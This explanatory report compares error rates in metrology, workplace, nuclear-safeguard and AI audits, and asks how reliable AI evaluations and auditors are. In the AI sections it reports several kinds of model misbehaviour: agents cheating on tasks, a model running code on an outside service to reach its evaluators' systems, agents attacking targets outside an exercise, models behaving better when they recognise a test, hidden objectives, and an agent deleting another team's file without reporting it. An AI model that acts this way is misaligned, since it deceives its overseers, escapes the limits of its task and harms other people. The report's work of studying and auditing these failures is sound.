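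Consumer's risk is the probability of accepting an item that breaks the specification, and producer's risk is the probability of rejecting one that meets it. In an audit, these are the probabilities of a missed violation and a false accusation. Error rates are easy to misread across fields because the guide also calls accepting a bad item a "false positive", which in an audit means a false accusation.

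The simplest rule is to accept every item whose measured value is within the limit. This often works if the measurements are precise, but an item measured exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being outside it. An inspector can reduce the consumer's risk by accepting only items measured some distance inside the limit, or reduce the producer's risk by rejecting only those measured some distance outside it.

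Speeding fines use a guard band outside the limit. In the guide's example, the limit is 100 km/h, the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, and the police want to be 99.9% sure before issuing a ticket. On a bell curve, 99.9% corresponds to 3.09 standard deviations, so the lowest speed they can act on is:

100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09) ≈ 107 km/h

If the police instead had to be 99.9% sure a driver was obeying the limit, they could clear only drivers measured at about 94 km/h or less. The calculation leaves out the base rate of speeding, so where hardly anyone speeds, the chance that an accused driver was innocent would be above 0.1%.

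Manufacturers more often put the guard band inside the limit. Suppose a supplier sells resistors that must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms, and 90% of those it makes comply. It measures them with a meter that has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms and rejects any that measure more than 0.18 ohms from the target. OIML gives the average results for 100 resistors:

| | Meets the specification | Breaks the specification | Total |
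|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 83 | 1 | 84 |
| **Rejected** | 7 | 9 | 16 |

The test reduces the share of bad resistors from 10% of those produced to about 1% of those sold, but 7 of the 16 resistors it rejects, or 44%, are good. A supplier can accept throwing away seven good resistors, but a regulator shouldn't use a test like this to accuse companies if 44% of the accusations would be false.

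The guide misinterprets the producer's risk in an example with ball bearings. It calculates a risk of 7.5% and concludes that about 75 of every 1,000 bearings that fail inspection conform, but the 7.5% is a share of all bearings produced. About 4.2% of bearings are defective and the inspection catches nearly all of them, so about 116 of every 1,000 bearings produced fail, and 75 of those 116 conform. About 65% of rejections are therefore wrong. If measurement specialists can confuse these two rates, a regulator reading an auditor's error rates could easily make the same mistake.

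In another of the guide's examples, cutting measurement uncertainty to a fifth of its original value lowers the producer's risk from about 1.5% to 0.07% and the consumer's risk from 0.1% to 0.04%.

An inspector can also use a cheap test to decide which cases need an expensive one. Nandrolone, a banned growth promoter, also occurs naturally in some animals, so it has a legal threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. In the guide's example, a laboratory adds a known amount of nandrolone to ten clean samples and finds that its readings have a standard deviation of 0.20. With so few samples, the laboratory must add a guard band of 0.37 to the threshold for 95% confidence. It treats a sample that reads 2.37 or more as suspect, and a confirmation procedure follows, much as anti-doping laboratories can test an athlete's second sample.

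### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with what they find. The agency's basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

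A false alarm occurs when the statistics indicate that material is missing although nobody has diverted any. The IAEA sets the probability of a false alarm before running its tests and generally keeps it small, for example 1%. This limits the number of discrepancies its staff must investigate and gives states considerable protection. Its usual targets for the probability of detecting a diversion are 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on how intensively it decides to check. At the lowest target, it accepts an 80% chance of missing a diversion in a given check, but repeated checks can raise the overall chance of detection. If evidence of a diversion persisted through ten independent checks, each with a 20% chance of finding it, the overall chance would be 89%.

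These targets were set less scientifically than their precision suggests. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed numerical values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections. The IAEA accepted them on that basis, not as requirements.

For items that inspectors can count, the targets determine the sample size. Suppose a store holds 200 sealed containers with 1 kilogram of plutonium each, and someone has emptied eight of them to obtain a significant quantity. The chance that a random sample misses all eight depends on how many containers the inspectors open.

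| Chance of choosing at least one empty container | Containers to open |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6 |
| 50% | 17 |
| 90% | 50 |

The inspectors must also recognise an empty container when they measure it. If they had a 90% chance of choosing exactly one and their instrument identified it 80% of the time, the chance of detection would be 72%. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* notes that these calculations rely on assumptions such as equal diversion and constant mass. If a thief took a little from every container, any container the inspectors chose would have material missing, but their instruments might not detect the loss.

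Large plants that process plutonium in bulk are a harder problem. Suppose a plant handles 1,000 kilograms between stock-takes, and the measurement uncertainty for the total is 1%, or 10 kilograms. A 1% false-alarm rate then requires a threshold of about 23 kilograms. If someone removed 8 kilograms, the alarm would go off only about 6% of the time. The chance of detection would reach 90% only if they took about 36 kilograms, more than four significant quantities.

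An agency can freely choose both its false-alarm rate and its detection target only if its measurements are good enough to achieve both. In a 1990 paper, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that technical and political obstacles prevented the IAEA from meeting its detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

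An alarm leads to further checks before anyone accuses a state. When a sample turns up a defective item, inspectors can draw up a follow-up sampling plan. A broken seal or odd camera footage doesn't necessarily mean that material is missing, so inspectors measure the material itself to find out. The state can offer explanations. If the IAEA finds these explanations and its routine inspections inadequate, it can consult the state about a special inspection, which may involve additional places or information. A statistical alarm can't by itself establish non-compliance, which means a violation of the state's safeguards agreement.

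This sequence matters because diversion is rare, so most alarms could be false even at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### What can transfer to AI

The table compares the error rates in the examples with what follows a finding.

| Regime | Chance of flagging a compliant party | Chance of missing a violation | What follows a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a payment control | 34%, if managers skip 2% of approvals | 5%, if they skip 5% | More checks on the accounts |
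| Workplace air, one carbaryl sample | 5%, if exposure is at the limit | 50%, if exposure is 23% over | A citation |
| Resistor inspection | 8% | 10% | The supplier scraps the resistor |
| Nuclear safeguards | About 1% | 10% to 80%, by chosen level | Further measurement and consultation |

An error rate that is reasonable in one row could be disastrous in another. The PCAOB warns auditors that risk levels used in other fields aren't necessarily appropriate for audits, because an audit combines many related tests. An AI regulator should therefore be wary of adopting 5% simply because accountants and workplace inspectors use it.

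OSHA's three outcomes correspond to the three zones of the 400-trial test, so an AI regulator could adopt them directly. It could also treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, as the IAEA does. The PCAOB's rule on missing paperwork would suit AI audits of record-keeping. If a developer had to log every change to a safety filter and couldn't produce some of the entries, the auditor could count the missing ones as failures.

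The statistics for testing controls also apply to such audits almost unchanged. An auditor could take a random sample of 60 filter changes and check whether someone approved each one. If a developer had made only four releases, she could examine all four instead of sampling.

Guard bands are harder to transfer to tests of a model's behaviour. JCGM 106 applies to an item with a single measurable quantity that has an essentially unique true value, such as the amount of carbaryl a worker breathed on a given day. A model's rate of harmful answers varies with the mix of requests, so it has no such value unless the rule specifies which requests count and how often each type occurs. A regulator can specify the requests, along with the model's version and settings, but the measurement then applies only to those conditions.

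The instruments differ too. OSHA's inspectors calibrate their pumps before and after each day of sampling, using devices accurate to within 1% and calibrated annually, with traceability to the national standards institute. For nuclear inspectors, the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* sets target uncertainties for different measurement methods. An AI auditor often has no reference model with a known failure rate to check a test against. And unlike a kilogram of plutonium, which is the same in every inspection, a benchmark score means less after developers have trained models on the questions.

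An auditor could copy the nandrolone laboratory by planting known violations among the answers she gives to an automated grader and counting how many it catches. This would measure how often the grader misses planted violations, though natural ones might be harder to recognise.

OSHA's error formula shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose a model may fail at most 5% of tests, and it fails 30 of 400, or 7.5%. The standard error from chance is 1.3 percentage points. Subtracting 1.645 times that gives a lower limit of 5.3%, which counts as a violation under OSHA's rule. Now suppose prompt choice and grading errors together add another standard error of 2 points, independent of the first. Combining the two as OSHA does, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, lowers the limit to 3.6%, and the result is inconclusive. More trials of the same kind would reduce only the 1.3 points.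 The auditor would need an observed failure rate above 8.3% to show a violation, however many trials she ran. If she leaves out the second error because nobody has measured it, she is in effect assuming it is zero.

This calculation assumes that the second error is as likely to help the developer as to hurt it. JCGM 106 likewise assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for any known bias. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results are biased in the developer's favour, and a guard band based on random error does not account for that bias.

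Older inspection regimes already deal with subjects who behave differently under inspection. OSHA tells inspectors to make sure that the employer hasn't cut production during air sampling. The IAEA has to consider that states may falsify records, substitute dummy fuel or borrow material from another plant during an inspection, so it uses seals, cameras, unpredictable visits and simultaneous inspections of several plants. AI auditors could similarly sample real use at unannounced times and compare it with the test results. But IAEA inspectors can usually settle a suspicion by measuring the material, whose weight doesn't depend on whether it is being observed. Until AI auditors have a comparably independent check, a failed behavioural test is better treated as a reason to investigate, like an IAEA alarm, than as a finding of a violation, like an OSHA citation.

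## How reliable AI evaluations and auditors are now

OSHA can attach an error margin to an air sample because its laboratories have measured how accurate their readings are. AI auditors are only starting to collect such figures. A wrong result can come from the test questions, the program that grades the answers, the instructions and tools given to the model, random variation between runs, or the auditor's own judgement. Researchers published measurements of all five in 2025 and 2026, but few of these show how often an audit would accuse a developer that had complied.

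Whether a test error leads to a false accusation or a missed violation depends partly on the rule. A test that marks correct work as wrong makes a model look less capable than it is. This counts against the developer if the law requires a medical model to answer 90% of questions correctly, but it helps a violator pass if the law caps a model's hacking ability.

### Faulty test questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers widely used to report their models' coding ability. Each problem comes from a bug fixed in an open-source project. The model reads a description of the bug and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests.

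OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts each. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix and rejected other correct ones. For example, one problem's tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

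These were the hard problems, so 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But even if the other 362 have no flaws, 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, or 16%. The research group Epoch AI had earlier been confident that the share of flawed problems in the whole set was between 5% and 10%.

The audit also found that models had memorised some answers, which inflates their scores, whereas strict tests lower them. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the problems or their solutions, which means it had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail it remembered from the software's release notes, which the hidden tests required but the problem description left out.

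OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. An automated pipeline flagged 200 of its 731 public problems as broken, and OpenAI reports that human engineers identified 249. According to The Decoder, some tests are too strict and others are too shallow to catch incomplete work. Scores had meanwhile reached 80.3%, or 587 problems. If the engineers' count is right, only 482 problems are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones, whether by luck, from memory or because the tests were lenient.

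Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, have similar faults. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a study by Zhu and colleagues of ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks and seven had flawed scoring. In one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, presumably because the correct outcome was often to leave the booking unchanged. A developer's score on those tasks could therefore overstate its agent's competence.

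Some violations have no test questions. Another study in Caban's review sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the abilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. None of them covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. An auditor who relied on those benchmarks would clear every developer on all three.

### Automated graders

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so auditors often have a program or another language model grade them. To find out how well this works, researchers compare its verdicts with those of human graders. The usual measure for two graders is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

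kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when violations are rare. If 95% of answers are harmless, a grader that never reports harm agrees with a perfect human grader 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

Caban cites Gurram's measurements of how well automated graders agree with human graders, using a measure of agreement called kappa. A program that looked for matching text had a kappa of 0.05 with each of two human graders. A panel of three language models reached 0.43, and a single model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.57. The two humans reached 0.84 with each other. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 for any score that decides compliance, which only the humans met.

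Even from a good kappa, a regulator can't tell whether the grader more often flags harmless answers or misses harmful ones. Suppose humans find 100 harmful answers among 1,000, and two automated graders score the same answers.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught, out of 100 | 44 | 90 |
| Harmless answers flagged, out of 900 | 4 | 99 |
| Harm rate reported | 4.8% | 18.9% |
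| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Grader B would fail a compliant model under a 15% limit, and Grader A would pass a violating model under a 6% limit. An auditor therefore needs to publish the grader's false-positive rate and sensitivity separately. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 did not report even a chance-corrected measure of agreement, such as kappa. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different failings, so the share may not be typical.

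The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search records of its hacking tests for cheating, which it defines as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated its false-negative rate on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. They treat the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds, but give no false-positive rate for the monitor. If it sometimes wrongly flags legitimate shortcuts as cheating, the true cheating rate could be lower than the reported one.

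Language models can also supply false evidence. Caban had three models classify the 55 papers and quote a sentence to support each classification. Between 8% and 10% of the quotes didn't appear in the paper. An auditor can catch these with a text search, and should run one before showing a developer any quote supplied by a model.

### Instructions, tools and surroundings

A model's behaviour can change a lot when the auditor changes something that the rule doesn't mention. Levy and Perl cite a finding by Stanovsky and colleagues that slightly rewording a harmful request, without changing its meaning, makes leading models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. An auditor who tries only one wording of each request will therefore tend to miss violations that a malicious user could find by trying several. If each new wording independently had a 5% chance of producing a harmful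 answer, a user who tried ten would succeed about 40% of the time.

The instructions can matter even more. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate was 33.0% under the ordinary instructions and 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. If a law limited cheating to 10%, the same group of models would fail under the first set of instructions and pass under the second. Four models cheated more after a warning, but each model had only 23 runs under each set, so one extra case raised its rate by about four percentage points.

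Other agents can have an even larger effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents shared a record of one another's work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. An auditor who tests one agent at a time could therefore clear a system whose agents will mostly cheat when they work together. An auditor who plants a successful cheat in the record could make almost any developer look guilty.

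Caban also cites tests by Seshadri and colleagues in which a language model played a shop customer and an AI agent tried to help. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people, simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Audits that use simulated customers could therefore lead to false accusations or missed violations, depending on the mix of tasks.

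The formatting of a test also affects a model's scores. El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a change in spacing can shift scores substantially, and that models may fail badly when a test leaves out the format they saw in training. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to use standardised, state-of-the-art evaluation methods, but El Filali and Bedar point out that it gives little guidance on what these are. Two auditors could therefore both follow the law and report quite different scores for the same model.

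A mistake in a test's setup can even provoke misconduct. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that no model could solve it. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The behaviour was real and worrying, so reporting it wouldn't be a false accusation. But a cheating rate calculated from impossible tasks would exaggerate how often the model cheats on ordinary ones.

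### Differences between runs

A model can behave differently when an auditor repeats exactly the same test, so chance can produce a false accusation or a missed violation. More runs reduce this risk, but researchers differ greatly in how many they do. OpenAI ran o3 64 times on each programming problem before choosing which problems to audit, whereas Kouremetis ran each model once on each exercise under each set of instructions.

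Random variation in the grader is more dangerous because it doesn't average out. Wei and colleagues, cited by Caban, report that language-model judges are 91–98% self-consistent. Suppose a grader reverses 2% of its verdicts at random, and a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests. The grader wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers, adding about two percentage points to the measured rate. It also misses 2% of the harmful answers, but this subtracts only 0.02 points. The model appears to give harmful answers about 3% of the time, three times the true rate. More test questions would make the auditor more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

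When violations are rare, even an unbiased grader's errors are mostly false accusations. In this example, grading each answer three times and taking the majority verdict would lower the measured rate to 1.1%. Repetition can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time, and it helps less if the grader is inconsistent only on borderline answers. Inconsistency may be worse when grading open-ended writing. Haldar and Hockenmaier, also in Caban's review, called some judges' repeated ratings almost arbitrary in the worst case.

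### The auditor's judgement

Even careful expert review can miss many flaws. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three software engineers independently checked each problem to remove faulty ones. The later audit found 82 flawed problems that had all passed that check.

Reviewers also disagree more when they have to interpret the evidence. In Caban's survey, three language models and Caban classified the same 55 papers. They agreed well on which statistic each paper reported, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters) of 0.83. They agreed less on whether the statistic was suitable, with an alpha of 0.55, and individual raters faulted between 61% and 84% of the papers. The papers contained the facts for both judgements, but the second required raters to apply a standard, as auditors must when they decide whether a risk report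 is adequate.

Researchers test auditors by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking them to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result suggests that auditors are more likely to miss a violation when they can only exchange messages with the model.

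Anthropic later had an AI agent play the same game. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and combining the results of many investigations raised this to 42%. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, extends the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that they don't admit to when asked. AuditBench found that some investigative tools worked well on their own but did little to help an AI auditor that used them. A regulator therefore can't assume that an auditor with better tools will catch more violations.

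Every model in these exercises had a hidden objective, so the results measure sensitivity, and even a team that accused every model would do well. The results don't show how often the same auditors would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

### How the errors combine

Caban argues that errors at different stages of a test multiply. Caban gives each of three stages a validity score between 0 and 1: the choice of tasks, the simulation of users or surroundings, and the grading. The validity of the whole test is then at most the product of the three scores. If the stages score 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the test scores at most 0.42. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, which assumes that the stages fail independently. If the same company's models write the tasks, play the users and grade the answers, they may share blind spots, and the real figure could be lower.

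The formula is useful for showing why a test shouldn't be judged by its best stage, but a regulator can't convert 0.42 into a chance of false accusation because the three scores measure different things, such as how closely the tasks match real ones and how often graders agree. Caban also couldn't calculate the grading score for any of the benchmark configurations in the paper, because none had a published comparison between the grader and human judges.

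Error rates are easier to apply. Take the earlier test with a 5% limit and 400 trials, in which 30 failures support a finding of violation. Suppose a model really fails 3% of the time. If 3% of the test questions reject good answers, and the grader wrongly fails 2% of the remaining good answers, the measured failure rate is:

1 − (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.98) = 7.8%

The auditor would expect about 31 failures and would have roughly a 60% chance of accusing this compliant developer, compared with less than 0.1% if the questions and grading were perfect. Errors can also protect a violator. If a model fails 8% of the time and the grader misses 40% of the failures, the measured rate is 4.8%, and the chance that the auditor finds a violation falls from 67% to about 1%.

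### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the highest rate, 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

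Faisal reports that the scenarios take place in 11 software environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. That implies at least 125 runs per model. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which, if it is a 95% interval, is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce.

But repeated runs of one scenario may add little information. In the extreme case, an agent always cheats in some scenarios and never in others, so the repeats add nothing and each model effectively has only 25 observations. The table shows how often two models with the same true cheating rate would differ by at least the observed amount, first with 140 independent runs each and then with 25.

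| Models and cheating rates | 140 independent runs | 25 scenarios, repeats add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | 12% | Almost always |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | About 30% | Almost always |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) and Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) | Under 1% | 35% |
| Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 5% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) and Grok 4.7 (50.9%) | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

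A regulator could rely on the last difference, which is too large to be luck on either assumption, but not on the order of the top few models. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 falls between these two in reliability, and it is weaker evidence if someone picks it out after seeing the results. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so even if all the models were equally honest, nine or ten pairs would differ at the usual 5% significance level.

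Comparing the models scenario by scenario would make better use of the data. Every model faces the same scenarios, so this removes the effect of some scenarios being more tempting than others. Faisal says Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which would allow at least a rougher version of that comparison.

An auditor could use the tracker to judge some models against a fixed limit, but not all of them. If a law capped cheating at 5%, the result for Claude Opus 5.5 would be inconclusive, because its interval includes 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra would pass, because its upper bound would be about 4% with 140 independent runs. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would fail by a wide margin.

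These verdicts apply only to Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, and other scenarios could give very different rates. AISI ran its hacking tests 475 times per model, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. These models are older than the leaders on the tracker, so the comparison doesn't show which test is harsher. With 475 runs per model, the difference between 14.1% and 9.1% is probably real in those tests, but the difference between 14.1% and 11.4% could be chance.

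The definition of cheating is also open to dispute. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan counts overstepping a boundary as cheating, but a developer could argue that the agent was careless. A regulator that wanted to use the cheating rate in a legal case would need to know how often independent reviewers agree with Gray Swan's labels.

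Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which avoids the contamination that inflated scores on SWE-bench Verified. But outsiders can't easily look for faulty questions, as OpenAI's engineers did. If a regulator relied on private tests, it could let a neutral expert inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. For now, the tracker is good enough to help a regulator decide which models to examine first, but a developer's place at the top of the list shouldn't count as proof of compliance.

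### False-positive rates still missing

Researchers have measured the share of test questions that are faulty, which differs from the share of compliant developers that a test wrongly flags. In OpenAI's audit, 35.5% of the problems examined had tests that were too strict, but a correct fix can still pass such a test if it happens to use the expected names. Measuring the false-positive rate would require submitting many solutions known to be correct and counting how many the tests reject.

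The only published reliability figure for an automated grader is often its rate of agreement with humans, and some graders have no published figure. The agreement rate counts false positives and missed violations together, and a grader's error rates can change when it grades a new kind of question.

There is less evidence about human auditors' false positives. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested human auditors on both sabotaged and honest cases. The auditors had only a 59% chance of rating a sabotaged case as more suspicious than an honest one. If 1% of cases were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the cases they flagged would be sabotaged.

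There appears to be no published false-positive rate for a complete audit of an AI developer, from the choice of tests to the final report. To show with 95% confidence that her false-positive rate is below 1%, an auditor would have to examine 299 compliant cases without making a false accusation. If 5% of all cases are violations and audits detect 80% of them, the rate would have to be below about 0.2% for 95% of accusations to be true. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 1,500 compliant cases, again with no false accusations.

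To reach that number, a regulator could build up a set of test cases, each smaller than a whole company. Engineers could prepare compliant cases, such as company records with every required report in place or models trained to stay well within a limit, and mix them with cases that contain planted violations, without telling the auditors which are which. The organisers would need to vary the cases, because similar ones add less evidence. They could start by adding models with no hidden behaviour to benchmarks such as AuditBench, which currently don't penalise an auditor for accusing every model.

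## Why stated error rates fail in practice

Even an auditor who had tested herself on 1,500 compliant cases couldn't assume that her false-positive rate would hold in a real audit. It holds only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use, the test covers what people use the model for, and she runs it only once. deVadoss calculates how much the error rate can change when those conditions fail. The figures come from simulated developers, not audits of real AI systems, so they show how large the errors could be under stated assumptions. Most of the simulations use the same test as before, with a 5% limit on failures, 400 trials and a pass for 11 failures or fewer.

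### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often showed it, citing the model's system card, the technical report that a developer publishes with a model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

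A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so developers also search its written reasoning for signs of awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation built from 54,218 of the company's own coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Because several models had produced the original work, OpenAI gives more weight to a different check, in which a model was shown a real and a simulated record and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

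In Apollo Research's scenarios, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test far more often, in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, said that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), one of the main findings in OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) was that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course. One comparison between two models is weak evidence for that forecast, but every source here shows the same trend.

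All the rates estimated from models' written reasoning are probably too low. Li and colleagues call them a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay legible as training continues.

To see what recognition does to an audit, deVadoss supposes that a model recognises a share d of the test cases and fails those less often, by a fraction ε. If its true failure rate is p, the audit measures:

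p × (1 − d × ε)

deVadoss sets ε at 60%. A model that fails 6% of the time in real use and recognises every test case then fails only 2.4% of the audit, and it passes 74% of the time. The table shows how often models over the 5% limit would pass.

| Test cases recognised | True failure rate 6% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 25% | 1.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
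| 50% | 8.7% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 75% | 33% | 6% | 0.6% |
| All | 74% | 37% | 12% |

If Apollo's 50.6% were the true recognition rate, Astra would belong near the middle row. But the 60% is an assumption, and it matters as much as the recognition rate because the formula uses only the product of the two. System cards contain much more information about how often models notice tests than about how much their behaviour changes when they do. OpenAI did one partial check. Across all the simulated coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. Stated awareness of tests therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could.

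Recognising a test can also lead to a false accusation, because a model may behave worse when it takes its surroundings to be simulated. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises. It attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, but the institute doesn't yet know how far this affected its actions. Suppose a compliant model fails 4% of real tasks but 6% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises every task in an audit as a test, its chance of being found in violation rises from 0.1% to 13%. Still, a developer couldn't defend itself just by saying that its model had recognised the targets as fake, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models wrongly described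 parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped.

### Auditing real use in secret

deVadoss's remedy is a sealed audit, which takes its cases from real use and keeps the selection secret until the work is done:

1. Before the first task arrives, an independent auditor randomly chooses which ones to examine, for example 400 of the next 20,000.
2. She publishes a cryptographic commitment to that list. It works like a sealed envelope on public display, which nobody can read and she can't alter.
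3. The model does its work as usual.
4. Reviewers grade the chosen tasks afterwards, and the auditor opens the envelope so that anyone can check that she graded the ones she had picked.

The model can't behave better on the audited tasks because, when it acts, nothing distinguishes them from the other tasks. A model that fails 6% of real tasks therefore fails 6% of the sealed sample on average. However good it is at recognising tests, it passes only 0.2% of the time, when the sample happens to include unusually few of its failures.

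The same sample can be used to grade auditors. If an auditor had certified the model at 2.4% based on an ordinary test, her estimate would be compared with the real rate of 6%. A regulator could use such comparisons to decide whose licence to renew.

A sealed audit requires graders who can tell afterwards whether each task failed, which is easy when a program crashed but hard when the model gave advice that the user may never have followed. The model must not be able to observe the grading while it works. The graders must be independent, because a developer that controls them can corrupt the result even if the auditor chose the sample well. The graders also need access to real users' conversations, which raises privacy problems that invented prompts avoid.

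A sealed audit also can't clear a model before anyone uses it. It suits a renewal, or the restricted period that follows an inconclusive test. A developer could audit its employees' use before release, but OpenAI warns that its internal coding work differs from what customers do, so the results would be an imperfect guide to how the model behaves for customers. For a first release, the regulator still has to rely on tests that the model may recognise, and it should treat the resulting failure rate as a possible underestimate.

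### When the developer chooses the scope

An audit before release also requires someone to estimate how the model will be used. Suppose a model fails 2% of office tasks and 12% of medical questions, and its customers will use it for 60% office work and 40% medicine. Its overall failure rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12%, or 6%, which is over the limit. If the developer says that medicine will make up only 10% of use, and the auditor picks her test cases to match, the expected failure rate in the test falls to 3%, and the same model's chance of passing rises from 0.2% to 46%.

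deVadoss would have the developer file the expected shares as a formal declaration and pay a penalty that depends on how well they match later use. Each time someone uses the model, the regulator takes the declared share of each kind of use, subtracts 1 for the kind that occurred and 0 for the others, and adds up the squares. With the false declaration of 90% and 10%, an office task scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and a medical question scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. At the true mix these average 0.66. The honest declaration would average 0.48, and no other declaration does better. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

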